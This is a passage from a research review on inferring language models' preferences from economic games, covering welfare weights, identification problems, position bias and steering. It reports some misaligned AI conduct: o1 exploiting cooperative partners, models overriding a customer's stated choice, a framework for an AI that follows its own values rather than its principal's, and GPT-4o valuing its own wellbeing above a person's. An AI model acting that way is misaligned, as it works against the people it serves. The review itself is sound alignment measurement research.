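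Expectations probably don't explain the whole difference, though, because the reasoning version in every pair also gave 8 to 21 percentage points less in the dictator game, where nobody else's choice matters. In the OpenAI and Gemini pairs, cooperation fell much more than giving did, partly because cooperation is all or nothing, so a small shift in preferences or expectations can reverse the choice. Claude with extended thinking, by contrast, gave 9 points less as a dictator but still cooperated more than 90 percent of the time in both of the other games.

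Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning within one model, which avoids comparing models that differ in other ways. GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of single-step trials but only 33 percent of trials with 15 steps. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and they were not neutral. In an example that Li and Shirado give, the last step is to consider uncertainty "and ensure self-interest", so the plan had already partly determined the model's answer.

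Over ten rounds, groups of less cooperative models earned fewer points. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by exploiting their contributions, but the group's total earnings fell as the number of o1 players rose.

Strategy can't explain some of the disagreements between studies. In the same dictator game, DeepSeek-R1 gave 28 percent in Li and Shirado's experiment and almost always nothing in Polachek and colleagues'. The main reason is probably that Polachek and colleagues adapted their instructions from an experiment with Indian villagers whose designers had chosen the wording to elicit low offers. If so, the wording changed R1's giving by more than the 21-point difference between R1 and DeepSeek V3 in Li and Shirado's results.

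### A famous experiment or a learned convention

Economists have run the dictator and ultimatum games for decades, and the results are almost certainly in language models' training data. A model may recognise the experiment and give the answer it associates with that experiment. Or it may have learned a general convention that people should divide things fairly, and apply it to any similar situation, including unfamiliar ones.

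Models do recognise these games, but they sometimes mistake one for another. When Cook and colleagues asked Phi 4 to justify an offer of 40 percent, it answered that offers of 40 to 50 percent "are commonly accepted". That is true of the ultimatum game, but in the game Phi 4 was playing, Player A keeps everything if the offer is rejected and so has no reason to seek acceptance. Gemma 3, which always offered zero, made the same mistake, reasoning that the other player would take "something rather than nothing". Models can apparently draw on the literature for arguments for both generosity and selfishness, so recognising a game does not by itself explain a generous offer.

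Explanations like these are also weak evidence of what produced the number. Araujo and Uhlig acknowledge this, yet they rely on the models' explanations to dismiss what they call Parrot Mode, in which a model merely copies published results. The models' offers are better evidence against it, because averages of 7.5 and 68 percent are far from the 40 to 50 percent that people usually offer in the ultimatum game.

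Horton and colleagues provide similar evidence from the Charness–Rabin games. When assigned no motive, Llama 3 70B tended to favour its own payoff, and the other three models tended to favour the larger total. The original study is almost certainly in their training data, but all four models chose quite differently from its participants, so they had not simply memorised how people chose. They may still have learned the paper's main conclusion, that people care more about raising payoffs, especially those of the worst-off, than about reducing differences between them.

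The layout of the menus also makes it uncertain whether the models care about the total. When told to care only about the total, GPT-4o chose the option labelled "Right" in five of the six games. A model that always answered "Right", regardless of the payoffs, would give the same answers in all but one game. Randomly swapping the two labels would show whether a model is choosing an outcome or a position.

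Cook and colleagues' most direct test of whether the models recognized the game was to disguise it as a currency trade with the same payoffs. In this version, a trader may offer a bank a discount of *p* but gets the full price if the bank refuses. Offers moved towards zero, and those from both Llama 4 models fell to exactly zero. The models' written reasoning also referred less to the academic literature.

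This result is consistent with recognition of the famous experiment, but equally consistent with a fairness convention. Few people think a currency trader owes a bank half of the position, so someone who always splits a windfall evenly would also refuse the discount. The disguise hides the experiment but also removes the social situation. A better disguise would keep two people with an equal claim to something and change everything that looks like a laboratory game.

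Cook and colleagues could also shift offers without disguising anything, by steering the models' activations towards fairness or self-interest. Giving the models personas usually had much less effect. Profiles of 60 fictional people explained about 65 percent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6 percent in each of the six other models tested. The even split seems to depend more on the situation than on the character the model is playing.

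The comparison between advising and acting is stronger evidence against recognition as the whole explanation. A model should recognise the game equally well whether it advises Player A or acts as Player A, because the game is the same. Yet Llama 4 Scout recommends offering 1 percent as an adviser and offers 45 percent as the player. Convention can explain this difference, because people generally expect an adviser to serve the client and someone dividing a windfall to be fair. Post-training that rewards loyalty to a user and modesty about the model's own interests can also explain it.

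Polachek and colleagues added a sentence to the ultimatum game telling the models to decide as a human would. Offers rose in seven of the ten models, and most of those seven were already more generous than people. If the models were recalling how people actually played, their offers should have moved towards the human results. What these models have learned about human giving is closer to how people think they should behave than to how they behaved in the experiment.

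Rewording a scenario can at least rule out that a result depends on one text. In a separate experiment, Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a shop acts fairly when it raises the price of snow shovels after a storm, a scenario from a well-known 1986 study. They gave the model political views ranging from socialist to libertarian, and the more right-leaning versions generally judged the increase fairer. The pattern held in ten new scenarios, such as a bakery before a holiday, and in ten more that GPT-4 had written to break it. The model was therefore generalizing beyond the original scenario, but the experiment tested its opinions about prices, not how it divides money itself.

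The cleanest allocation tests would use games that no one has published. *General Social Agents* does this for strategic games by combining rules into 883,320 variants, nearly all of which are surely absent from any training data. In a random sample of 1,500, GPT-4o without special instructions predicted people's first moves less accurately than versions prompted with a theory of how people reason about each other. Nobody seems to have built a comparable set of games for generosity. In many games in such a set, an equal division should leave both players worse off than some unequal division would. Otherwise, a model that has learned only to split things evenly would look like one that cares about the other player.

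## Why choices alone do not settle what a system wants

Researchers might be able to use unpublished games to distinguish a model that cares about the other player from one that repeats a convention, but the difficulty is more general. An agent's actions depend on what it wants, what it believes about its options, and how it chooses an action given those wants and beliefs. An allocation task records only the action, so a researcher who infers a welfare weight from the choices has to assume something about the agent's beliefs and how it decides. Economists call this an identification problem. Data *identify* a quantity if only one value of it is consistent with both the data and the assumptions.

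### A low weight or a doubtful gift

Suppose each dollar a dictator gives up brings the other player *m* dollars, and the dictator keeps everything until *m* passes 5. Under the simple formula, a dictator with welfare weight *w* gives when *w* × *m* is above 1. Since this dictator starts giving when *m* passes 5, its *w* is 1/5, or 0.2.

But the dictator may suspect that transfers often fail. If it puts the chance of arrival at *q*, a dollar given up is worth *w* × *q* × *m* to it on average, and the choices show only that *w* × *q* is 0.2. Three very different dictators fit:

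| Welfare weight *w* | Believed chance of arrival *q* | Gives when *m* passes | Gives when *m* passes, if kept money takes the same route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |

Adding more prices to the same game can't separate *w* from *q*, because the two always appear multiplied together. The menu in the last column can, because the dictator's own money passes through the same unreliable transfer. A kept dollar then also arrives with probability *q*, so *q* cancels and the switching point depends on *w* alone.

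A researcher can also ask the dictator how likely the gift is to arrive, but this relies on a stated belief. The researcher can instead offer it a choice between a point if the gift arrives and a point with a known probability, which works only if the dictator wants points. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a disease separately from the diagnosis. However, putting a probability in the prompt also shifted the costs that the models' decisions implied.

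Doubts about delivery are reasonable for a language model, since in most of the experiments described so far nobody receives anything. A model that took this into account would put *q* near zero for both payoffs, and its split would then depend on something else, such as a convention. A model can also be wrong about what the options are. *Choice via AI* (2026) analyses an AI that may misread the menu a person wants to choose from, so it can make a bad recommendation without having a bad preference.

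An agent's wants and beliefs can both be reversed without changing its action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine Alice at poker with a full house that only four tens would beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. An observer could better tell which is true by watching her play a hand when she knows Bob's cards.

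### What the logit model can recover

Even after settling what the chooser believes, a researcher must assume how its utilities lead to choices. The usual assumption is the logit choice model, in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(*U*/*λ*). Here *U* is the option's utility and *λ* sets how noisy the choice is, as temperature does when a language model samples. Multiplying every utility and *λ* by 10 leaves every probability unchanged, so no amount of choice data can reveal the scale of the utilities. Yamin and colleagues follow the common practice of fixing *λ* at 1 and reporting only ratios.

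The welfare weight is such a ratio. Let utility be *a* × own payoff + *b* × other party's payoff, and suppose a model can give up 10 points to bring the other party 30. It does so 11.9 percent of the time. When the same sacrifice brings 60 points, it does so 73.1 percent of the time. The log-odds of giving are −2 and 1, so

−10*a*/*λ* + 30*b*/*λ* = −2

−10*a*/*λ* + 60*b*/*λ* = 1

Subtracting gives *b*/*λ* = 0.1, and then *a*/*λ* = 0.5. Dividing the first by the second cancels *λ* and gives *w* = *b*/*a* = 0.2. Either menu alone would give one equation in two unknowns, which would not determine *w*, much as with Cook and colleagues' estimates of inequality aversion.

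These data can't show whether *a* is 0.5 with a *λ* of 1, or 50 with a *λ* of 100. One model may respond more sharply than another to every payoff because it cares more or because it errs less. Knowing the sampling temperature doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the scores divided by the temperature could come from a strong preference that the model computes unreliably or a weak one that it computes exactly.

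Using the ratio also assumes that the noise is the same in both menus. If the noise might differ, only the signs of the log-odds are informative. Giving less than half the time at 30 points implies that *w* is below one third, and giving more than half the time at 60 points implies that it is above one sixth. This range is much less precise than the estimate of 0.2, but it rests on a weaker assumption.

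### Any reward fits any behaviour

Computer scientists face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. It represents those goals as a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the agent behaves optimally and, in the easiest case, that the observer knows what it would do in every situation. Even then, many reward functions fit the behaviour. A function that assigns zero reward to everything always fits, because it makes all actions equally good.

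One proposed solution is to pick the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the most. This rules out the zero reward, but it is a convention for choosing among candidates and adds no evidence about the agent. If a dictator keeps 600 and leaves 400 when it could have kept 300 and left 700, its choice fits any welfare weight *w* up to 1. The chosen option is better by 300 − 300*w*, which grows as *w* falls, so maximizing this margin would mean selecting the most negative weight allowed and labelling the dictator spiteful.

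Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They describe it by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy (what the agent does in every situation). The observer knows the whole policy and must infer both the reward function and the planner from it. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy regardless. A model that gives away half its money therefore fits a reward for helping people and a reward for hurting them equally well.

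Three pairs fit any policy whatever:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Take the action with the highest reward | 1 for what the system actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Take the action with the lowest reward | −1 for what the system actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Do what the system actually does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

The script that always prints "30" really is a case of the bottom row.

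Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these pairs, even though they look contrived. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running a pair's planner on its reward reproduces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each pair in the table is the policy plus a few lines of code, so all three are close to this minimum. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

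Favouring the simplest explanation also doesn't distinguish the intended pair of objective and decision rule from its mirror image. A system that maximises own payoff + 0.5 × other party's payoff makes the same choices as one that wants both parties to lose and always picks the worst option for that purpose. The second description adds only two minus signs. A perfect GARP score doesn't rule it out either, because the test is based on the assumption that the chooser wants more points.

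The claim that any reward can fit any policy is certain. The claims about simplicity require a "reasonable" programming language, because one could invent a language in which the intended pair is a single character. The final step, that the intended pair is clearly more complex than the contrived ones, is only a conjecture. The argument for it is that a full account of a human planner would need to include many details, and people disagree about which of them are irrational. For example, irrelevant digits from their social security numbers change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

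That argument may not carry over to AI systems. If a programmer writes an agent that computes own payoff + 0.5 × other party's payoff and takes the maximum, the intended pair is about as short as a program can be. Nobody knows whether a trained language model contains anything so simple. But the mirror image is as much of a problem for the simple agent as for a person, because reversing both signs adds equally little complexity in either case.

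### Whose preferences an agent's choices show

When a model acts for someone, its choices may reflect that person's preferences, its own, or a third party's. In an experiment in *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023), a language model chose a film for a customer whose first preference was a Nazi propaganda film and whose second was a romantic comedy. It chose the romantic comedy, *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, in all 480 cases. That choice was in line with OpenAI's interests, but it also matched the customer's second preference, and a model with a general aversion to propaganda would have made the same choice for anyone.

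Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, works out when such influences can be separated. He assumes that the person (the principal) chooses by a Luce rule, which gives each option *x* a positive value *u*(*x*) and picks it with a probability proportional to that value. This is the logit model again, with *u* = exp(*U*/*λ*). The AI has values *v* of its own, and its choices are a mixture:

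P(*x*) = *α* × *u*(*x*)/Σ*u*(*y*) + (1 − *α*) × *v*(*x*)/Σ*v*(*y*)

The parameter *α*, which he calls compliance, is the probability that the AI follows the principal on a given occasion. Alignment is how similar *u* and *v* are.

Under a single Luce rule, the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. A mixture of two different rules violates this property, and the violations make it possible to separate the two rules. As a concrete version of one of Suleymanov's abstract examples, suppose an AI negotiating for a client can accept settlement A, B, or C, where A suits the client best and C suits the client least.

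| Menu | Client picks A, B, C | AI picks A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| A and B only | 3/5, 2/5 | 7/15, 8/15 |

With all three settlements available, the AI looks indifferent. Remove C, and its odds of picking A over B fall from 1:1 to 7:8. To recover *α*, write P for the AI's probabilities and H for the client's, with a subscript for the number of settlements on the menu:

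Δ = P₃(A)P₂(B) − P₃(B)P₂(A) = 1/45

Φ = [P₃(A)H₂(B) − P₃(B)H₂(A)] + [H₃(A)P₂(B) − H₃(B)P₂(A)] = 2/45

Δ measures how much the AI's own odds shift between the menus, and Φ is the same comparison made across the AI and the client. Suleymanov proves that *α* = Δ/Φ, which is one half here. Subtracting the client's half of the mixture shows that the AI itself values A, B and C in the proportions 1:2:3, the reverse of the client's 3:2:1. The AI appeared indifferent because it followed the client's preferences half the time and its own, opposite preferences the other half.

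If the observer sees both parties' choices and those choices differ, the observer can use the model to identify *α* and both sets of values, apart from their scale. If the choices are identical, the AI may share the client's values, or it may have quite different values and comply perfectly. Which is true matters because a small drop in compliance does little harm if the values agree but could do a lot if they conflict.

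Often the observer sees only the AI's choices. Suleymanov shows that with at least four options, and odds that shift between menus, the observer can infer both sets of values and the mixing weight in all but exceptional cases, but can't tell which set belongs to the AI and which to its client. An AI that follows its client 75 percent of the time produces the same data as one that follows its client 25 percent of the time, if the two sets of values are swapped.

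The paper is theoretical and has no data from real models. What it attributes to "the AI's own values" is whatever the client's values don't explain, which could instead be a developer's default or a misunderstanding of the client. *Should I State or Should I Show?* notes that an agent with no preferences of its own can still be misaligned, because people can't fully articulate what they want. Odds can also shift between menus for reasons unrelated to a client, as they did when Buchanan and Foster added an inferior third investment. Suleymanov's model partly guards against this by requiring Δ/Φ to be the same for every pair of options and menus that breaks the single-rule property. But the model needs choices that vary, so it can't be applied when an AI model picks the same film 480 times out of 480.

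### How far assumptions and further tests help

Armstrong and Mindermann think inference is still possible. People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. The paper calls these normative assumptions. For a language model in an allocation task, a researcher might assume that the model prefers more points to fewer and that its mistakes are random.

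A researcher can at least state such assumptions and test what they jointly imply. If the odds between two options shift when a third appears, a single utility function with logit noise is wrong somewhere, although the data don't show which part is at fault. Some assumptions about error are unusually easy to check with a language model, because one can rerun the prompt, swap the order of the options and measure how much the position matters. (Some methods estimate preferences and errors together.)

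Treating a tendency to choose the first option as an error is still a judgement, though few would dispute it. It is harder to say whether the DeepSeek model that offered humans far more than AIs was showing a bias or a preference. Even if a set of assumptions passes every test, its mirror image remains possible because it predicts exactly the same choices. The theorem therefore leaves only a modest version of this reply, which is that tests can reject a set of assumptions but never show that it is the only one that works.

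Varied menus help once the planner is fixed. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that if the chooser is optimal, watching it in enough environments removes all the ambiguity except harmless differences such as scale. The transfer menu and the second price of giving both work this way. But varied menus do not overcome the theorem, which holds even when the observer knows how the agent would behave in every possible situation.

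Looking inside the system may reveal more than its choices do. If Alice were a program, an observer could see whether the program estimates its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Researchers can do something similar with open models, but only if the parts they examine represent what their labels suggest. The "pain direction" in the button experiment may not represent pain, because steering along it did not make models treat relief as a gain.

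The theorem doesn't make a system's choices harder to predict. All the pairs that fit a policy agree about every choice the policy covers, so someone who only wants to know how a model will divide a budget can ignore the differences between them. The agents in *Should I State or Should I Show?* that learned from people's earlier choices had only 13 to learn from, which is rarely enough to identify a unique preference. For about half of the people, they still did better than agents given a written description, and for a quarter they did worse.

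Real observers have a harder task than the one in the theorem, because they see only a sample of choices and not the whole policy. A welfare weight of 0.2 implies that the model will usually keep its points on a new menu whenever *m* is below 5, whereas a reward that only lists the observed choices implies nothing about new menus. The weight's prediction can be tested, which is a good reason to prefer the weight to the list, even though neither is uniquely correct.

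The choice of pair also matters when somebody wants to change the system or act on its behalf. Suppose two systems make the same choices, but one is trying imperfectly to maximise everyone's payoff and the other is trying to minimise it and failing. Correcting their mistakes would make the first do more good and the second start to do harm. Armstrong and Mindermann had this kind of use in mind, and they cite a result that an observer who knows nothing about the true reward can't guard against the risk. Whatever the observer does, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss. A fitted welfare weight can therefore summarise well how a model divides money today and still be a poor basis for predicting what it would do after further training.

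## How stable the fitted preferences are

Whether a fitted welfare weight holds for the model's next choice depends on what changes between the two choices. The model can give a different answer when a researcher runs the same prompt again. The researcher can also reorder the options or reword the question without changing the payoffs, or give the model a different role, and the developer can train the model further.

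A fitted weight may stay the same under some of these changes and not others. If it varies when the researcher reruns the same prompt, collecting more samples solves the problem. A weight that shifts with the order of the options reflects the layout as well as the model's preferences. A new role can be a good reason for the model to choose differently, since an adviser shouldn't behave like a player. Further training changes the model itself, so what matters is how little training it takes to shift the weight.

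### Ranking 500 outcomes

The best-known claim that language models have stable utility functions comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed these in pairs to 23 models and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked about each pair ten times in each order. By their own account this is mainly a stated-preference method, because the model says which outcome it prefers and its answer has no consequences.

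They fitted a Thurstonian model, a close relative of the logit choice model. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability of preferring *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks *x* 84 percent of the time. The fit is good if the estimated means and variances correctly predict comparisons that the researchers held back.

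The fit improved steadily with model size. Larger models were also more decisive and rarely had cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. For the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choices. Linear readouts of a large model's internal activations predicted its choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did, so the model seems to represent the ranking internally.

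This is good evidence that large models can rank outcomes consistently. It is weaker evidence that they have values of their own, because knowing what people generally welcome and dread would be enough to order most of the list. Larger models also have more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data.

The ranking was also stable under many irrelevant changes. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities correlated strongly across seven languages and across versions of the questions with typos, different wording, different option labels or long stretches of unrelated programming text. Changing the sampling temperature made almost no difference to the estimated mean utilities (correlations above 0.99). However, a correlation across such varied outcomes mostly reflects the large differences in utility, and estimates of how a model trades one life against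 another depend on small differences.

### How many lives for one

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number *N* of a good *X*, such as lives in a particular country, and fitted a curve to the resulting utilities:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

If two countries have the same slope *a*, one life in the first is worth exp((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*) lives in the second. For GPT-4o, roughly 10 American lives were worth one Japanese life, and roughly 10 Christian lives were worth one atheist's life.

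Mazeika and colleagues applied the same method to the wellbeing of particular individuals, measured in quality-adjusted life years. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, which they call selfish. Their text gives this ranking but not the exchange rate. They also say that GPT-4o valued the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. On their chart, those humans are Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin, and the other AI ranks below the middle-class American.

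A quality-adjusted life year is a year of human life in full health, and it isn't clear what a language model would gain from one. This may therefore not be a direct estimate of how a model weighs its own interests against a person's.

The rates between countries don't have this problem, but they are easy to misread. With equal slopes, a rate of 10 means that the model prefers one Japanese life to one American life as strongly as it prefers ten American lives to one. The strength of both preferences depends on *a*. Suppose the two variances in the Thurstonian formula add up to 1. If *a* is 1, the model picks the ten lives over the one, and the Japanese life over the American, 99 percent of the time. If *a* is 0.1, it makes each of these choices only 59 percent of the time. The first model is alarming because it has a strong national bias. The second barely distinguishes between nationalities,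 but it is also alarming because it barely distinguishes between one death and ten.

A small slope also makes the exchange rate sensitive to small shifts in utility. The fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3, so if rewording the question shifted one country's curve by 0.2, the correlation across 500 outcomes would barely change. With the slope *a* at 0.1, the same shift changes the exchange rate by a factor of 7.4. The robustness checks on the ranking therefore don't show that the exchange rates are robust.

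Mazeika later wrote in an online discussion that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. Some readers concluded that the effect disappears in reasoning models, but he did not claim that. Still, a system that really had to choose between lives would probably reason first, so the one-letter answers are a poor guide to what it would do.

### Option order and forced choice

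The prompt doesn't offer "these are equal" as an answer, so a model that values two lives equally still has to choose A or B, and its choice is recorded as a preference. If the model breaks ties at random, the effect averages out over repeated trials. If it breaks them by position, presenting each pair in both orders cancels the effect. Any other consistent way of breaking ties, such as favoring certain words, biases the fitted utilities.

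When models have no clear preference, they often choose by position. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever option came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues average the results from both orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and interpret that split as indifference. They support this interpretation by showing that averaging makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting other comparisons.

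The better predictions are inconclusive, because averaging would also help if the model had both a real preference and a position bias. Suppose a model's preference for *x* over *y* adds 1 to the log-odds that it picks *x*, while position adds 3 when *x* is listed first and subtracts 3 when *x* is listed second. The model picks *x* 98 percent of the time when *x* comes first (log-odds of 4) and 12 percent when *x* comes second (log-odds of −2). The average is 55 percent, which looks like near-indifference. Correcting the log-odds for position, instead of averaging the probabilities, recovers the preference of 1, which corresponds to picking *x* 73 percent of the time if position had no effect.

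Economists have a simple way to tell whether a chooser is indifferent between *x* and *y* or has a preference hidden by position bias. They offer a slightly better version of *x* against *y* in both orders. An indifferent chooser should pick the improved *x* both times. If position bias is hiding a preference, the slight improvement won't be enough to overcome the bias when *x* is listed in the worse position.

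### Six tests on visible scores

Buchanan and Foster do correct the log-odds. Their investment task involves risk, not giving, but it measures instability more precisely than any of the allocation experiments. For the seven open models among their twelve, they use the answer tokens' scores directly as utilities, which removes sampling error. For most of the tests on the five closed models, they had to estimate probabilities from repeated answers.

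They ran six tests, each with an index from 0 to 1:

- *Completeness*: the model answers with one of the listed labels. Most models did so almost always, but Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens.
- *Monotonicity*: an investment with a higher return and lower risk gets the higher probability. All twelve models scored 1.000.
- *Continuity*: as one investment gradually improves from worse than another to better, the model's preference crosses over somewhere in between. All twelve scored 1.000.
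- *Transitivity*: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857 and the other eleven at least 0.957, where guessing would give 0.5.
- *Reflexivity*: two identical investments get equal probabilities.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the odds between two investments stay the same when a third appears that is worse than both.

The models did much worse on the last two. Given two identical investments, Llama 3.1 8B gave its favoured label about 58 percent of the probability, Ministral 3 about 96 percent, and GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet nearly all of it. Favouring a label can lead to a worse choice when the options are close in value, though, as Buchanan and Foster rightly note, it does no harm when they are identical.

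Independence scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. For a single menu, a score of 0.122 means that the useless third option changed the odds by a factor of about 15. A change that large could reverse a 2-to-1 preference for one investment over the other, but a 1,000-to-1 favourite would still win easily.

These scores make Llama look far more stable than Gemma, but this is partly because Llama responds weakly to everything. One percentage point of expected return moves its log-odds by only 0.039, compared with 1.482 for Gemma. Dividing each model's disturbance by its response to one point of return converts the disturbance into points of return, though only roughly, because the published scores are averages over many menus.

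| Model | Independence score | Shift in log-odds | Log-odds per point of return | Shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.482 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.322 | 1.65 | 0.632 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.920 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), fine-tuned to be nearly risk-neutral | 0.948 | 0.10 | 1.001 | 0.1 |

In these units, Gemma is the steadiest of the three untrained models and Llama the least steady. Log-odds shifts in allocation tasks should be converted the same way, because a shift that seems small can equal many dollars when a model responds weakly to payoffs. Researchers should therefore report how much money would offset the effect of swapping the options. The investment task doesn't predict how large that sum would be when the choice is about another person's payoff.

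### Favourite names and numbers

A model's choices can be consistent without reflecting anything it values. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked five models which of two first names, two numbers or two invented cities they preferred. For each kind of item, each model made 20,000 comparisons, covering 200 pairs in both orders with 50 paraphrases of the question.

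The models chose the larger of two numbers in 70 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model. In 65 to 75 percent of cases, they chose the name that was more popular for babies in 2020, and four of the five models significantly favoured names that start with a vowel. For comparison, Blumer and colleagues simulated choosers with random rankings, and these mostly scored near 50 percent on such features.

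Few people would conclude that these models care about the number 907. A model that always chose the larger number would still be perfectly consistent, like the script that always prints "30", so a good Thurstonian fit can't distinguish a concern for human lives from a preference for larger numbers. The tie-breakers in a forced choice may therefore also be quite regular, and swapping the order of the options doesn't remove tie-breakers of that kind.

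A bias toward larger numbers could distort the results of a dictator game, because the model answers with a number. The model would appear more generous when it states how much it gives and less generous when it states how much it keeps. Blumer and colleagues used bare numbers, so the effect on sums of money is unknown. Asking for the amount given in half the trials and the amount kept in the other half would cancel most of any such effect.

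Position effects varied between models, and between tasks for the same model. GPT-5 Mini picked the first option 51 percent of the time for names but 39 percent for cities. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first name 82 percent of the time. A position correction estimated on one task therefore can't be applied to another. Small wording changes also strengthened or weakened particular preferences, often for no apparent reason.

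*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about surveys of models' cultural values. The results were unstable across presentation formats, and a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict its agreement on others. These findings and the strong correlations in *Utility Engineering* can both be true, because a model can rank curing a disease above receiving a kayak under nearly any wording, but its choice between two reasonable positions on a survey question may change with the wording.

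### Roles and personas

Models can switch between rankings on request. When Mazeika and colleagues began the prompt with a line such as "You are Joe Biden", the model produced a different utility function for each politician. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those of Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. Finding one coherent ranking therefore doesn't show that it is the only one the model has.

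Giving also changes with the persona, but much more in one direction than the other. In the dictator game of Zhang and colleagues, a "selfish" persona cut Llama-3.1-8B's giving from 46.4 to 22.1 percent, while a "generous" one raised it only to 49.1 percent. The default lies 90 percent of the way from the selfish figure to the generous one, which suggests that the model already leans toward giving without a persona prompt.

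Zhang and colleagues then looked for differences inside the model between the two personas. A model's internal activity at each layer is a long list of numbers in which many signals overlap. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites this activity as a combination of a few *features* from a very large set, because single features are often easier to interpret than the raw numbers. They compared prompts that differed only in the persona word and kept the 2,048 features most closely associated with the difference, or 0.024 percent of the total. Some of these features make the model more likely to write words such as "split" and "equal", and others make it more likely to write words such as "zero" and "minimal".

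To test whether features cause generosity or only accompany it, the researchers also ran the model on the generous prompt while replacing the values of selected features with those from the selfish prompt. Swapping 328 features that are relatively more active in multi-step reasoning tasks cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for 327 features linked to quick, associative judgments and 0.6 for a random set of the remaining features. The gap in giving between the two personas is 27 points, so the reasoning-related features account for a bit more than a third of it.

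Finally, they combined both groups of features into one steering direction and added it to the model's activity with no persona in the prompt. Pushing towards generosity moved gifts towards an even split, and pushing the other way moved them towards zero. The direction was derived only from dictator games, but it also changed the model's choices in other games. In the trust game, the share of its money that the model sent rose from 16.4 to 43.2 percent with a push towards generosity and fell to 2.8 percent with the opposite push. Contributions in a public goods game moved the same way.

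This is strong evidence that one internal direction influences choices in several games, but the direction may not represent concern for the other player. In the ultimatum game, the positive push raised the model's offers, but it also raised the lowest offer the model would accept. A responder who cared more about the other player should accept lower offers. A preference for even splits explains both changes better and also fits the 43.2 percent in the trust game.

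A general pull towards larger numbers might explain them as well. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues applied the same push to three trick questions with numerical answers, and the answers barely changed. But those questions have correct answers, which may hold a model in place in a way that a free choice of how much to give does not. A better check would be a numerical choice with no correct answer and no other player. (Cook and colleagues' steering towards fairness or self-interest raises the same issue.)

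### Training towards a chosen utility function

Steering lasts only as long as somebody applies it. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, changes the model itself. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, summarise an experiment that they and Amit Dhanda reported in 2025. They first had GPT-4o play prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games in both roles, with six sets of payoffs for each game, and asked it what it expected the other player to do. They then fitted a utility function with three parameters:

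| Parameter | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt (dislike of being ahead) | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Envy (dislike of being behind) | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Kantian weight (value on doing what would be best if everyone did it) | about 0 | 0.10 |

Guilt corresponds to *β* and envy to *α* in Fehr and Schmidt's function. A *β* of 0.67 implies a welfare weight of 0.67/0.33, or about 2, whenever the model is ahead. Taken literally, that weight means GPT-4o would give up two points so that the other player gains one.

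Chen, Hansen and Lu also report that GPT-4o's choices hardly responded to the payoffs, which makes that reading doubtful. A player that cooperates out of habit will look very guilt-averse, because this function accounts for cooperation that continues when the payoffs change by assigning the player a large dislike of being ahead. The estimate of 0.67 may therefore reflect habit rather than a tradeoff. Giving the model a selfish or Kantian persona moved its average choice modestly, but the model still did not respond much to payoffs.

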